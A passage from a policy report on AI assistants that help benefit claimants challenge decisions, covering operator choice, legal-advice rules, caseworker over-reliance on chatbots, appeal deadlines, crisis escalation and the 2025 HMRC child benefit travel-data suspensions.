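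Garfield shows that software can handle most stages of a routine dispute, but a debt claim is easier than many benefit appeals. The freelancer knew what work she had done and what her client owed her. A benefit claimant may not know the agency's case, and a disability appeal can depend on details of daily life that she finds hard to describe. A claimant deciding whether to appeal also needs advice on the merits of her case, which Garfield says it doesn't give, according to Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services*.

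### Should the agency run it?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that the AI system an agency uses to explain a decision could also help the claimant appeal, by setting out the deadline, the steps and the evidence that would strengthen her case. The agency has an advantage over a charity because it holds the file and can tell her which document was missing. It can also put a link to the assistant in every decision letter, whereas a charity has to wait for people to find it.

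The objection to having the agency run the assistant is that the agency is the opposing party. It made the decision, and in an overpayment case it wants the claimant's money. Caputo calls this danger "propaganda risk". An agency can mislead people without lying by choosing what to emphasise, and its explanation of a refusal might be a justification written afterwards to discourage appeals. He suggests requiring agencies to present credible alternatives, having outside reviewers sample what the system produces, and letting people sue over slanted answers. These safeguards suit public consultations on new rules, which he mainly had in mind and which organised groups watch closely, but they would protect an individual claimant less well. If a discouraging answer persuades her to give up, she is unlikely to learn that it was slanted, let alone sue.

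Even an honest assistant run by an agency will repeat errors in official guidance if that guidance is its only source. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, draws only on guidance published on the government's website. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), by its developers, reports that its accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%, but accuracy in following the guidance does not correct the guidance itself. In 2017, an assistant built on the Australian department's own material could have told Robodebt claimants how to look for old payslips, but not that a tribunal had rejected income averaging. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, a technology specialist at Amnesty International UK says he would be concerned if GOV.UK Chat gave any information that could dissuade people from claiming.

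Caputo would also stop the agency's system from recommending whether to appeal, because that would be legal advice. This removes much of the conflict of interest, but it leaves an information service rather than an appeals assistant. Agencies should therefore explain their decisions, state the appeal deadline and release the records and calculations in a form that other software can read. An independent organisation should run the appeals assistant.

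A charity or legal aid organisation has the fewest reasons to want a claimant to lose or give up. Government money can still pay for its assistant. The Ministry of Justice, which doesn't decide benefit claims, funded an update of one of Advicenow's forms, according to Advicenow's *PIP mandatory reconsideration letter tool*. The main weakness of these organisations is funding. Frontline Q, for example, has no income from fees and depends on grants. If an assistant's grant runs out, it may go on giving last year's rules.

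A company can afford more engineers, but its customers may include government agencies. A firm that sells fraud detection software to a benefits department should not also advise the people that software flags. If the company charges claimants a share of what they win, it has a reason to favor large backdated awards and little reason to take on a dispute over £15 a week. A law firm offers the best protection, because it owes its clients professional duties and has insurance if it fails them. But most claimants can't pay for one, and British benefit tribunals don't order the losing side to cover legal costs.

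The most workable arrangement is for a charity or legal aid organisation to run the service, with a named lawyer responsible for its legal content and a company supplying the software under contract. The contract should bar the company from working for the agency on the same benefit and from using claimants' conversations for anything outside the service. The legal confidentiality of those conversations also depends partly on who runs the service.

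### When information becomes legal advice

In the United States, each state decides who may practise law, and unlicensed practice can be a crime. Giving legal advice normally counts as practice, while giving legal information does not. "You have 90 days to ask for a hearing" is information, because it is the same for everyone who gets that kind of notice. "You should ask for a hearing, because the county left out your childcare costs" is advice, because it applies the law to one person's facts and recommends a course of action. Caputo admits that the distinction is blurry, and notes that legal aid organisations and court help desks work with it every day.

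To do its job properly, an appeals assistant has to go beyond general information and give legal advice. A disclaimer at the bottom of the screen won't necessarily change that, since a regulator can look at what the software told the person. In most states, the safest course is to have licensed lawyers at a legal aid organisation supervise the assistant. Some states also let trained non-lawyers give limited legal help. Frontline Justice's chief executive told LawNext that the rules in 13 states and the District of Columbia now allow community justice workers. ABA Journal's *Nonprofit, legal automation company design new AI tool to protect public benefits* more cautiously counts places that have "proposed or authorized" such programmes, so an operator should check its own state's rules.

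Rules on representation are looser at hearings. Federal regulations let a claimant bring a friend, relative or other spokesperson to a Medicaid or SNAP hearing instead of a lawyer. This helps a volunteer who uses an assistant to prepare, but the regulations don't clearly permit a company to offer legal advice through software to everyone in a state.

England and Wales are much more permissive. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities for authorised professionals, including conducting court litigation and speaking for somebody in court. Ordinary legal advice is not on the list, so a charity, a company or a neighbour may tell a claimant that she has a good case and should appeal. The First-tier Tribunal accepts representatives without legal qualifications. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legislation, but lay welfare rights workers advise claimants there too.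 Across the UK, however, only registered or otherwise authorised advisers may give immigration advice.

A British benefits assistant therefore doesn't need to become a law firm, and it has no legal reason to avoid the merits of a case, as Garfield does. But nobody is obliged to insure or supervise it. An operator that stays outside regulation should take on the important duties voluntarily, by insuring itself, naming a responsible person and giving claimants somewhere to complain.

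Firms can apply to the SRA for authorisation. It has since approved a second technology-only firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration. Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* explains that LawFairy's software follows coded decision paths rather than generating text with a language model. Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that no other country's regulator has taken the SRA's approach.

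### What happened when caseworkers used a chatbot

Most of these arrangements rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Its 125 participants, recruited in mid-2025, were caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits and had four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP and was asked not to look anything up. The questions covered the kinds of mistake that auditors find in real SNAP cases, and at least two specialists verified the correct answer to each.

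The researchers randomly chose 31 caseworkers to work unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had collected right and wrong answers from language models beforehand and made them look like live suggestions. They controlled how many wrong ones each caseworker saw, from none to 21. This let them compare ten levels of chatbot accuracy, which they grouped into three bands.

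| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Average score | Gain over unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

The questions were deliberately hard, and random guessing would have scored 20 to 25%. Even a poor chatbot helped on average, but the benefit levelled off as the chatbots improved. Caseworkers with the best chatbots scored only three points more than those with middling ones, and about 20 points less than they would have scored by copying every suggestion. On hard questions, people whose chatbot was always right answered correctly only 65% of the time.

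Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers got 38% right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18 points. The drop was largest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from about 75% to about 30%.

These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be to help caseworkers. Suppose caseworkers are right with probability *u* unaided, *r* after a correct suggestion and *w* after a wrong one. With a chatbot of accuracy *p*, their average score is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which is higher than *u* only if *p* is greater than (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*). Over all 35 questions, this threshold is (38 − 20) / (73 − 20), or about 34%. For the easy questions it is (75 − 30) / (85 − 30), or about 82%, though this estimate is rough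 because there were only four of them. Still, a chatbot that is right 80% of the time could improve an adviser's work on unfamiliar rules and make it worse on the rules she knows.

The Los Angeles caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference. Frontline Justice's chief executive told LawNext that justice workers now get an answer "that they knew was correct". Since the Los Angeles caseworkers did not know when their chatbot was correct, Frontline Q's operators should check whether their own users do.

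### What an adviser's review is worth

The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so nobody had to read a decision letter, find missing records or persuade a tribunal. The typical question took under 40 seconds, while an adviser preparing a real appeal has longer and can look up the rule. But the researchers had picked the clearest correct suggestions, and a real chatbot's answers are messier. Nava's chatbot scored 85% on multiple-choice questions and 76% on open-ended versions of them. The exact percentages therefore won't apply to appeals, but plausible wrong answers will probably still be hard to spot, because an appeal letter contains many statements about facts and law, any of which may be false.

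An adviser's approval is therefore weak evidence that a draft is correct, just as an official's signature is weak evidence that anyone examined an automated decision. The Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a pilot at a British debt charity in which advisers judged over 45% of AI-drafted letters ready to send and a further 47% to need only two or three minutes' editing. This is encouraging for letters that summarise a conversation the adviser has just had, because she knows what they should contain. But when a letter argues a point of law she rarely deals with, she might equally judge it ready to send because she missed an error.

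An operator can demand more of advisers when they review the software's answers. Where the adviser probably knows the answer, the software could ask for hers before showing its own, so that a wrong suggestion doesn't replace a correct first answer. Gosciak and colleagues recommend showing the exact words of the policy, though they had not yet tested whether this improves accuracy. They are less hopeful about general warnings, which may also reduce trust in correct answers. An operator can also slip drafts with known errors into its advisers' training and count how many they catch. If they catch few, the operator needs to use specialist reviewers or handle fewer kinds of case.

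More human intervention isn't always safer. Caseworkers with the most accurate chatbots often rejected correct suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues expect this to become the larger problem as chatbots improve. An adviser who overrules the software should be able to identify the rule or fact the software got wrong.

In ordinary cases, an assistant can reasonably explain the letter, work out the deadline and draft a reconsideration request without an adviser checking its work each time. The claimant should approve every document before it goes out, as Garfield's clients do. She can confirm what she earned and how her illness affects her, but she can't be expected to know whether the draft describes the regulations accurately. Specialists should therefore approve the legal content in advance and check a random sample of finished cases.

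### Cases to hand to a human at once

Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the questions that matter most to a client, such as eligibility. Applied to appeals, that would exclude almost everyone the assistant is for. A narrower rule is to hand over a case when a mistake would be hard to undo, or when the person needs something an appeal can't provide. The assistant should pass on the documents and the deadline, and confirm that a person has accepted the case. Giving the claimant a telephone number is not enough. These cases should go to a human immediately:

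- The claimant mentions suicide, violence or another immediate danger. She needs a crisis service or the emergency services now, and the appeal can wait.
- She has no money for food or medicine, or is about to lose her home. Appeals can take months, while an adviser may be able to get an emergency payment or delay an eviction.
- The agency alleges fraud, or invites her to an interview about a possible offence. What she writes could become evidence against her, so she should speak to a lawyer before she replies.
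- Her immigration status is uncertain, or the decision depends on it. A mistake could affect her right to stay in the country, and in the UK an unregistered service may not advise her on it.
- The deadline is a day or two away, or has already passed. The assistant should help her send a short protective request while it finds an adviser. In the UK, Disability Rights UK warns that once the extended limit for reconsideration has gone, only a special "any time" revision may remain, and only in some cases.
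- An appeal could cost her an award she already has. A tribunal that decides the case afresh may reduce the award as well as increase it, and somebody experienced should weigh that risk with her.
- The case needs judicial review or an appeal on a point of law. Time limits are strict, and a court may order the loser to pay costs. Child Poverty Action Group, a British charity, publishes template letters for advisers in CPAG's *Challenging decisions on points awarded*, but tells even them to consult its specialists before using the ones for judicial review.
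- She is terminally ill. Faster rules may apply, and she could die before an ordinary appeal is heard.
- A partner or relative may be controlling her money, phone or account. That person could read the conversation, and an official letter sent to the home could put her at risk.
- She can't understand what she is being asked to approve, even with help. Her approval then protects nobody, and she may need a person with legal authority to act for her.
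- The same apparent error turns up in several people's cases. Lawyers may be able to challenge the practice itself, as they did with Robodebt.
- She asks for a person. She may have a reason that she doesn't want to type.

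## Reading the decision letter, meeting the deadline and protecting income

If a case doesn't need a human immediately, the assistant can start with the decision letter, which the claimant will often photograph with her phone. Before considering whether the decision was right, the assistant has to establish what the agency decided, how long the claimant has to challenge it, and how she will manage for money in the meantime.

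### What the agency has decided

A language model can extract the benefit, the date, the amount and how to challenge the decision from the letter. It should then ask the claimant to confirm the date and the amount, because one misread digit in a blurred photograph could make her lose the appeal. Notices about American food benefits (SNAP) should contain most of the necessary information. The eCFR's *Notice of adverse action* requires a state that plans to cut a household's SNAP benefits to explain what it will do and why, and to mention the right to a hearing and the possibility of keeping the benefits until then.

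British overpayment letters are harder to interpret. *Dealing with UC overpayments* (Shaw, 2026), a paper for advisers, explains that the DWP can't recover a Universal Credit overpayment until it has changed the decision that awarded the money. It may announce the change only in an amended payment statement. The claimant may need to challenge that statement rather than the debt letter, and the time limit for doing so may already have started. The assistant should ask for both documents and work out which part of the decision she disputes, because a tribunal can hear appeals against only some parts.

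| What the claimant disputes | What she can do |
|---|---|
| The new award, or the size of the overpayment | Ask for reconsideration, then appeal |
| A £50 penalty for carelessness | Ask for reconsideration, then appeal |
| Having to repay a correctly calculated sum | Ask for a waiver; if the DWP refuses, complain or consider judicial review |
| The size of the monthly deduction | Ask the DWP to lower it; she can't appeal |

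The DWP can recover a correctly calculated Universal Credit overpayment even if it caused the mistake. It can normally recover a PIP overpayment only if the claimant misrepresented or failed to disclose something. The argument that the DWP made the mistake may therefore win a PIP appeal, but in a Universal Credit case it belongs in a waiver request, which asks the DWP to choose not to collect the debt.

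### Calculating the deadline

The model should read the date, and ordinary code should calculate the deadline. A model may well calculate it correctly, but a short program applies the same rule every time, and a lawyer can check how it handles awkward cases, such as a one-month time limit that starts on 31 January.

Under *The Tribunal Procedure (First-tier Tribunal) (Social Entitlement Chamber) Rules 2008*, a British claimant who loses at reconsideration must get her appeal to the tribunal within one month of the date the DWP sent her the result. *General powers and provisions*, the part of the rules that covers calculating time, sets the deadline at 5pm on the last day, or on the next working day if the month ends on a weekend or bank holiday. If the DWP sent the result on Thursday 26 November 2026 and it arrived on Tuesday 1 December, the month would run from 26 November.

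1. The month runs from the date of sending, so it ends on Saturday 26 December.
2. Sunday 27 December isn't a working day, and Monday 28 December is a bank holiday in place of Boxing Day.
3. The tribunal must receive the appeal by 5pm on Tuesday 29 December.

Counting from the day the letter arrived would put the deadline on 1 January, another bank holiday, and so move it to Monday 4 January, six days too late. The assistant should show her the legal deadline and a safer target, such as Friday 18 December, because the Christmas post is slow.

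The next-working-day rule covers the tribunal's procedure and not the earlier request to the DWP for reconsideration, so the program shouldn't add extra days to a reconsideration deadline that falls on a Sunday. Under the regulations on reconsideration, *Universal Credit, Personal Independence Payment, Jobseeker's Allowance and Employment and Support Allowance* (2013), a claimant whose letter gave no reasons gets 14 extra days if she asks for them within the month. The 14 days run from the end of the month or, if the reasons come later, from the day the DWP provides them.

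SNAP has two appeal deadlines. The Code of Federal Regulations (2025) gives a household 90 days to request a hearing, but to keep its current benefits while it waits, it must ask within the notice period, which may be only ten days from mailing. If a state mails the notice on Wednesday 2 December 2026, the ten days end on Saturday 12 December, but a request that arrives on Monday 14 December still counts. A household that asks in February will get a hearing but will normally have to live on the reduced benefit until then.

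States also differ. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Negative Notices* (2004) describes a notice period of 10 to 13 days, depending on the mailing date. Louisiana's *Continued Benefits Pending the Fair Hearing Decision* (2023) allows 13 days when the state sends the notice at the same time as it cuts benefits. An assistant that covers several states needs a separate rule for each, and should give the earlier date when it can't tell which rule applies.

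### When the deadline has passed

Special circumstances excuse a late reconsideration request only if they made it impracticable to ask in time, and a longer delay requires stronger circumstances. A claimant can't renew a request for extra time once the DWP has refused it, so her first letter should explain the delay.

She should give her real reason for the delay even if it sounds weak. In *KU v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2026), a couple had given incorrect information about their caring responsibilities and missed an extra payment for carers. The First-tier Tribunal refused to count their misunderstanding of the law as a reason, but it had applied the wrong regulation. The Upper Tribunal found that the right regulation didn't rule that reason out, so it extended the time and added the payment. The decision undermines guidance from Mental Health and Money Advice, a British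 advice service, which tells readers that the DWP won't accept a late request from someone who didn't know the law or the time limits. Ignorance won't excuse every delay, but an assistant that relied on that guidance would have told this couple to leave out their best explanation.

A claimant who asks for reconsideration within 13 months of the original decision can still appeal if the DWP rejects her excuse for being late. After that, her right to appeal depends largely on what she writes. *ADM Annex A*, the DWP's guidance for its staff, compares two people who ask about 15 months after a decision. One argues only that the award should have been higher and has no right of appeal. The other says a DWP officer's wrong advice led to an overpayment. Requests based on official error have no time limit, so this person can appeal even if the DWP denies the error. Writing "official error" without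 details achieves nothing, so the assistant should ask the claimant what the DWP did or told her and put the specific mistake in the letter.

Late appeals to the tribunal have better prospects. According to Osborne's *Too late to appeal?*, the DWP often doesn't resist an appeal made within 12 months of the deadline, and the tribunal then normally treats it as on time. After those 12 months, only a claimant who did everything she could to appeal in time can succeed, and even she rarely will.

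In the United States, a state that receives a SNAP hearing request after the 90-day deadline must treat it as a request to restore lost benefits. A claimant who never received the notice, as happened to many people in Michigan, should say so at once. CalFresh Guide's *Written notice required when the county plans to stop or change* notes that the appeal period may not start if the agency sends the notice to somebody who lacks mental capacity. In Australia, Legal Aid NSW's *Centrelink payments* lists a 13-week limit for decisions about payments but none for debts, so an old debt letter may still be worth uploading.

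### Keeping money coming in during the appeal

A household that requests a SNAP hearing within the notice period keeps its previous benefit unless it declines the money or its certification period (the months for which the state approved it) ends. If it loses the hearing, it must repay the difference. For example, if the state wants to cut $100 a month and the decision takes the full 60 days allowed, the household would receive about $200 extra while it waited and have to repay that amount if it lost. The assistant should explain this with the claimant's own figures and let her decide, since declining the money avoids a possible debt but leaves her with less food now.

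Universal Credit claimants have less protection. CPAG's *Recovery action* explains that the DWP keeps deducting an overpayment while the claimant appeals and refunds her if she wins, though it suspends recovery for most other benefits. She can still ask for a temporary suspension, smaller deductions or a complete write-off, according to Shelter's *Recovery of universal credit overpayments*. The DWP's current policy is to take no more than 15% of the standard allowance, which Shaw calculates as £63.74 a month for a single person aged 25 or over, and it can agree to take less. The assistant should collect details of her rent, bills and other debts and draft this request on the same day as the reconsideration request.

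The DWP waives recovery of overpayments only in exceptional circumstances. Claimants have the best chance if they described their situation accurately, were assured that the award was right, and ended up worse off because they relied on that assurance. In a 2023 case, the High Court confirmed that the DWP sometimes can't lawfully recover a Universal Credit overpayment. The assistant should therefore ask everyone with an overpayment whether they ever queried the amount and what answer they got.

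Services Australia's *Recovery of debts pending a reassessment, explanation or review of decision* requires staff to offer to pause recovery when someone requests an expert explanation of a debt, an internal review or a first tribunal review. The agency may also agree to keep paying a benefit during a review, and under Department of Social Services guidance the person will not owe a debt for that period if they lose. An assistant that gave Australians the American warning about repayment would discourage them from requesting money they could keep.

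### When a late form is faster than an appeal

Some people whose benefits have stopped don't need to appeal. Over 5 million people a month use an app from the American company Propel to check their SNAP balance, and about 200,000 of them have their payments interrupted. Propel's *Using AI to help SNAP recipients diagnose and restore lost benefits* traces most interruptions to renewals and six-monthly reports, where a missing signature or payslip can stop the money. Many people panic and apply again, which starts a new 30-day wait when a late form might have fixed the problem.

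Propel tested two remedies, each during one month's payments. In California, about 1,300 people used an online questionnaire that helped them find the likely cause and the right action to take. AI wrote the questionnaire's code, but users didn't chat with a model. California was a promising place to start because it accepts the six-monthly report up to a month late and lets people file it online. In spring 2025, about 1,000 people across the country used a chat assistant that combined a language model with a detailed written guide and passed problems it couldn't solve to Propel's staff. Of the people offered the chat, 53% used it.

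Both tests had a randomly chosen control group. Propel reports "modest but meaningful" improvements in how soon the next payment arrived and how many people got their benefits back in the same month. It gives no figures for either, so the tests support the approach but don't show how much difference it makes.

Speed matters because of the federal rules on renewals. A household that applied to renew on time but missed a step has 30 days after its certification ends to complete it, and the state then pays from the day the household completes it. If certification ended on 30 November and the claimant sends the missing payslip on 10 December, her benefits restart from 10 December, whereas a hearing requested that day could take until February.

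She may still need the hearing. If she had already sent the payslip in November and the agency lost it, the late copy would still leave her nine days' payment short. The assistant should get the form in first, then check whether the agency caused the gap and protect her right to a hearing until she has been paid in full.

### Asking for missing facts

The claimant usually knows facts that the letter leaves out, but may not realise that they matter. Steenhuis and Harvey (2026), in *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, studied how well language models draw out such facts. Their system, FETCH, helps the Oregon State Bar match people with the right kind of lawyer. Three inexpensive models propose follow-up questions, which another model merges.

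Staff who tried an early version complained about legal abbreviations and questions that people had already answered. The researchers rewrote the models' instructions twice. A language model used as a grader gave passing grades to 83% of the question sets before the rewrites and 90% after the second. An experienced attorney preferred the first rewrite to the second, by 79 to 64, but usually liked neither. The staff were happy only after the researchers used a stronger model, GPT-5, which they expected to add about $300 a year to the running costs.

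The researchers then wrote 200 cases in which the person leaves out a fact that changes the kind of lawyer needed. In 138 of them (69%), FETCH asked a question that would bring out the missing fact. The answers led it to correct 18 wrong classifications, but also to change 4 right ones to wrong. But FETCH asked the necessary question in only 2 of 20 domestic violence cases. In one such case, a person asks about separating but doesn't mention that their partner has cut off their access to the bank account.

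The result for employment disputes before a state agency is just as worrying for an appeals assistant. FETCH asked a useful question in 4 of 20 cases, and misclassified all four even after being told that the agency had scheduled a hearing. Results with real people may be worse, because a model supplied the missing fact whenever it fitted the question, whereas a frightened person may misunderstand the question or hold back.

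An assistant therefore shouldn't leave it to a model to think of the questions that protect a deadline or somebody's safety. It should ask everyone a short fixed set and let the model choose the rest. Suitable wording might be:

- "What date is printed on the letter?"
- "Has your money stopped, gone down, or do they want some back?"
- "Have they given you a date for a hearing or an interview?"
- "Is it safe to send messages about this to your phone?"

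The assistant should ask one question at a time and wait for the answer, because a person faced with five questions can easily answer two and forget the others. FETCH's evaluation didn't compare this with showing several questions at once. The assistant must also accept "I don't know" as an answer, and should respond by explaining where to look.

### Telephone, languages, relatives and disability

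A service that people can use only by typing will miss many of those who most need it. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people in which 16% of those with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, and chatbot users were more likely to have a job. A quarter of Propel's users had no account on their state's benefits website, even though all of them can use a phone app.

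The assistant should therefore offer the same help by telephone, read dates and amounts back to the caller, and post her the draft if she has no printer. FETCH's live version shows a telephone number on every screen, including error screens. For SNAP, a call can start the appeal, because a clear spoken request for a hearing is valid and the agency must complete the paperwork. The assistant can suggest that she say "I disagree with this decision and I want a fair hearing", and remind her to note the time of the call and the name of the person she spoke to.

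When a Propel user began writing in Haitian Creole, the chat assistant replied in the same language, although nobody had planned for it. Fluent replies can still contain mistranslated legal terms, so a bilingual adviser should check the important ones. The assistant should also keep the English term beside the translation so the claimant can recognise it on her letter. Appeals to the British tribunal must be in English or Welsh, and the claimant needs a translation of whatever she signs.

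Relatives often do the typing, so the assistant should ask who is using it. A son can enter his mother's details, but she should describe her own illness and approve the letter if she is able. If she can't act for herself, an appointee (someone with official authority to handle her benefits) can appeal for her, according to Shelter's *Ways to challenge a universal credit decision* (2021). People with disabilities may need to use a screen reader, dictate their answers, or save their work and finish later. Public Law Project's *From Pillar to Post* (2024), a study of British benefit deductions, found that weaknesses in the system did more harm to neurodivergent people and people with health conditions.

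### Distress and suicidal statements

Debt notices can be especially frightening. A person on a low income is told she owes thousands to the agency that pays for her food and rent, and she may feel accused of dishonesty. Two mothers told the Robodebt royal commission about sons who had died by suicide after Centrelink pursued them for debts. Suicide rarely has a single cause, but anyone building an assistant for people who receive these notices should expect some users to be at risk of suicide.

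In chatbot conversations that JUSTICE collected, some people seeking legal help described feeling "lost and powerless" or asked for emotional support. JUSTICE also points to evidence that chatbots trained to be friendly and validating make more mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. An appeals assistant should be kind without promising that a debt will disappear. Accurate information can also reassure people. For those intimidated by the phrase "fair hearing", Propel's *Benefits navigation and the potential of AI* suggests explaining that the hearing can take place by telephone, that they can bring someone, and that the agency often fixes the problem beforehand.

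If a claimant writes that she can't go on, the assistant should stop asking about the case and ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself. If she is, or if her answer is unclear, it should give her the emergency number and a crisis line (988 in the United States, Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK, Lifeline on 13 11 14 in Australia). It should encourage her to contact someone who can be with her, and it should bring in a trained member of staff. The staff member can also arrange for an adviser to make sure the deadline is met, so that the claimant doesn't have to think about it that night.

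Automatic filters need care, because a claimant may mention suicidal thoughts as evidence. Someone appealing a PIP decision might describe an overdose last year to show why she can't safely be left alone. A filter that ended the conversation at the word "overdose" would shut her out of the service for describing her disability. Steenhuis and Harvey similarly worried that a filter for violence would turn away people reporting abuse. The assistant should ask how she is feeling now and, if she is safe and wants to continue, help her put what happened into the appeal.

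## Obtaining the reasons and finding the error

Once the assistant has protected the claimant's deadline and income, it can look for the mistake. The decision letter rarely contains enough information to find it. A mother who reads that she appears to have left the country can reply that she hasn't, but she can't explain the agency's error until she knows which records it relied on. The assistant needs those records, the rule the agency applied, and the calculation.

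### Asking for the file

In the UK and the EU, anyone can make an access request, which requires an organisation to hand over the personal data it holds about them. The request is normally free, and the organisation must reply within a month, or up to three months if the request is complicated. Australians can use freedom of information law to get their own files. An American household that appeals a SNAP decision can read its case file before the hearing and get free copies of the relevant pages.

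A request for "everything you hold" invites delay. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a British organisation has to make only a reasonable and proportionate search, and it can pause the time limit while it asks what the person wants. The assistant should therefore draft a specific request, such as:

- "Every record you used to make this decision, with its source and date."
- "The calculation, with the figures for each week or month."
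- "Any data match, risk score or fraud flag on my claim, and what caused it."
- "The rule and the staff guidance you applied."
- "What the official who made the decision looked at."

Rules and guidance aren't personal data, so the agency could refuse to provide them, but there is no harm in asking. The claimant shouldn't wait for the reply before she challenges the decision. A British agency has a month to answer, which is as long as she has to request a reconsideration, so the assistant should send both letters on the same day and explain in the reconsideration request that further reasons will follow.

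Freedom of information law also covers records that aren't about any one person, including staff guidance, data-sharing agreements, pilot results, and figures on the share of matches that were wrong. British public bodies normally have 20 working days to reply. These records are the same for every claimant, so the organisation running the assistant should request them once and reuse them.

Agencies can withhold details that would help people evade fraud checks, and they often do so for risk scores. Even then, an agency should be able to tell the claimant which facts it is relying on, such as the date of a flight, because otherwise she can't answer them.

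### What European law requires an agency to explain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes safeguards. The person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two court cases about credit scores have strengthened these rights, and benefit claimants can use the reasoning in both.

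SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, could argue that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision, while the bank couldn't explain the number. The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in 2023 by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By the same reasoning, an agency can't always avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an official approve whatever the software suggests. But the ruling concerned lending, and a benefits risk score that only prompts an official to open a file may not affect the claimant seriously enough for those rules to apply.

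In a 2025 case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much an organisation must explain about an automated decision. A phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The organisation has to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can tell which of their data it used, MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. It doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the question to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

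The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the 2025 Act relaxed the British rules on automated decisions. Agencies can now let software make significant decisions alone in most circumstances, provided they tell the person, let her respond, and give her a human review if she asks. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as the health records used to decide disability benefits. British courts can take the Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA judgments into account but don't have to follow them.

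These British safeguards apply only when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement", so an agency can avoid them by showing that an official really considered the case. The access request should ask what the official looked at. If the official looked only at the software's result, the claimant can argue that the involvement wasn't meaningful.

### The child benefit suspensions of 2025

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. In August 2025 it began a large search for parents who had moved abroad without telling it. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC checked claimants against Home Office travel records. By the end of October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 of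 them and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel records alone couldn't show where somebody lived. Most of the data came from passenger details that airlines send before a flight, so the records included people who never boarded. HMRC used only flight data, so a parent who flew to France and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned.

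HMRC had reduced these errors in a 2024 pilot. Experienced staff first checked the tax records for signs that a parent was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost money. Those staff weren't available for the full scheme, so HMRC used temporary workers. It decided the employment check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension. The Home Office search also grew from the previous 12 months to the previous five years, which HMRC noticed only after the scheme had started.

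Many parents then struggled to prove that they had never left. Those who had travelled to European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the scheme. In late October it stopped opening new cases, brought back a simpler employment check, and let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK. By April 2026 it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

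HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament that by late July about 14,400 of the parents had turned out to be eligible and 9,300 had not. Both figures are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to parents who didn't reply, so some of the 9,300 may have been eligible people who missed the letter or gave up. The National Audit Office points out that the telephone confirmations required less evidence and may have let some ineligible people through.

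Northern Ireland had the worst results. Of 826 families there whose benefit HMRC suspended, 744 (90%) were eligible. Many people in Northern Ireland fly from Dublin, and the land border has no passport checks. The Detail's *Around 90% of NI parents were wrongly targeted* describes a mother who flew from Belfast for a short holiday and came home through Dublin. The Home Office had no record of her return. HMRC asked her for three months of bank statements, hospital records and letters from her child's school.

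The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the travel data had been wrong in nearly 80% of the pilot's Northern Irish cases. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 such cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). But 140 cases are enough to notice an error rate that high if somebody looks at Northern Ireland separately.

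HMRC told the National Audit Office that it didn't use automated decision-making, because its staff decided whether to suspend each payment. In the busiest week, they opened 5,240 cases without the employment check that would have cleared many of the parents. A claimant who relied only on her rights against automated decisions might therefore have failed, even though the travel match had effectively decided the suspension. She could still have used an access request to get the flight record and show what was missing from it.

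HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks employment first, uses ferry and rail records, leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland, and gives parents a month to reply before suspending anything.

### A search order for errors

Once it has the file, the assistant should start with the errors that are easiest to prove. If the agency used somebody else's record, for example, the person appealing doesn't need to argue about what it means.

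1. Wrong person or record. Compare the name, date of birth, address and reference number on each record with the claimant's own. She should also recognise every employer, bank account and journey. The child benefit data included travel records that belonged to other people.
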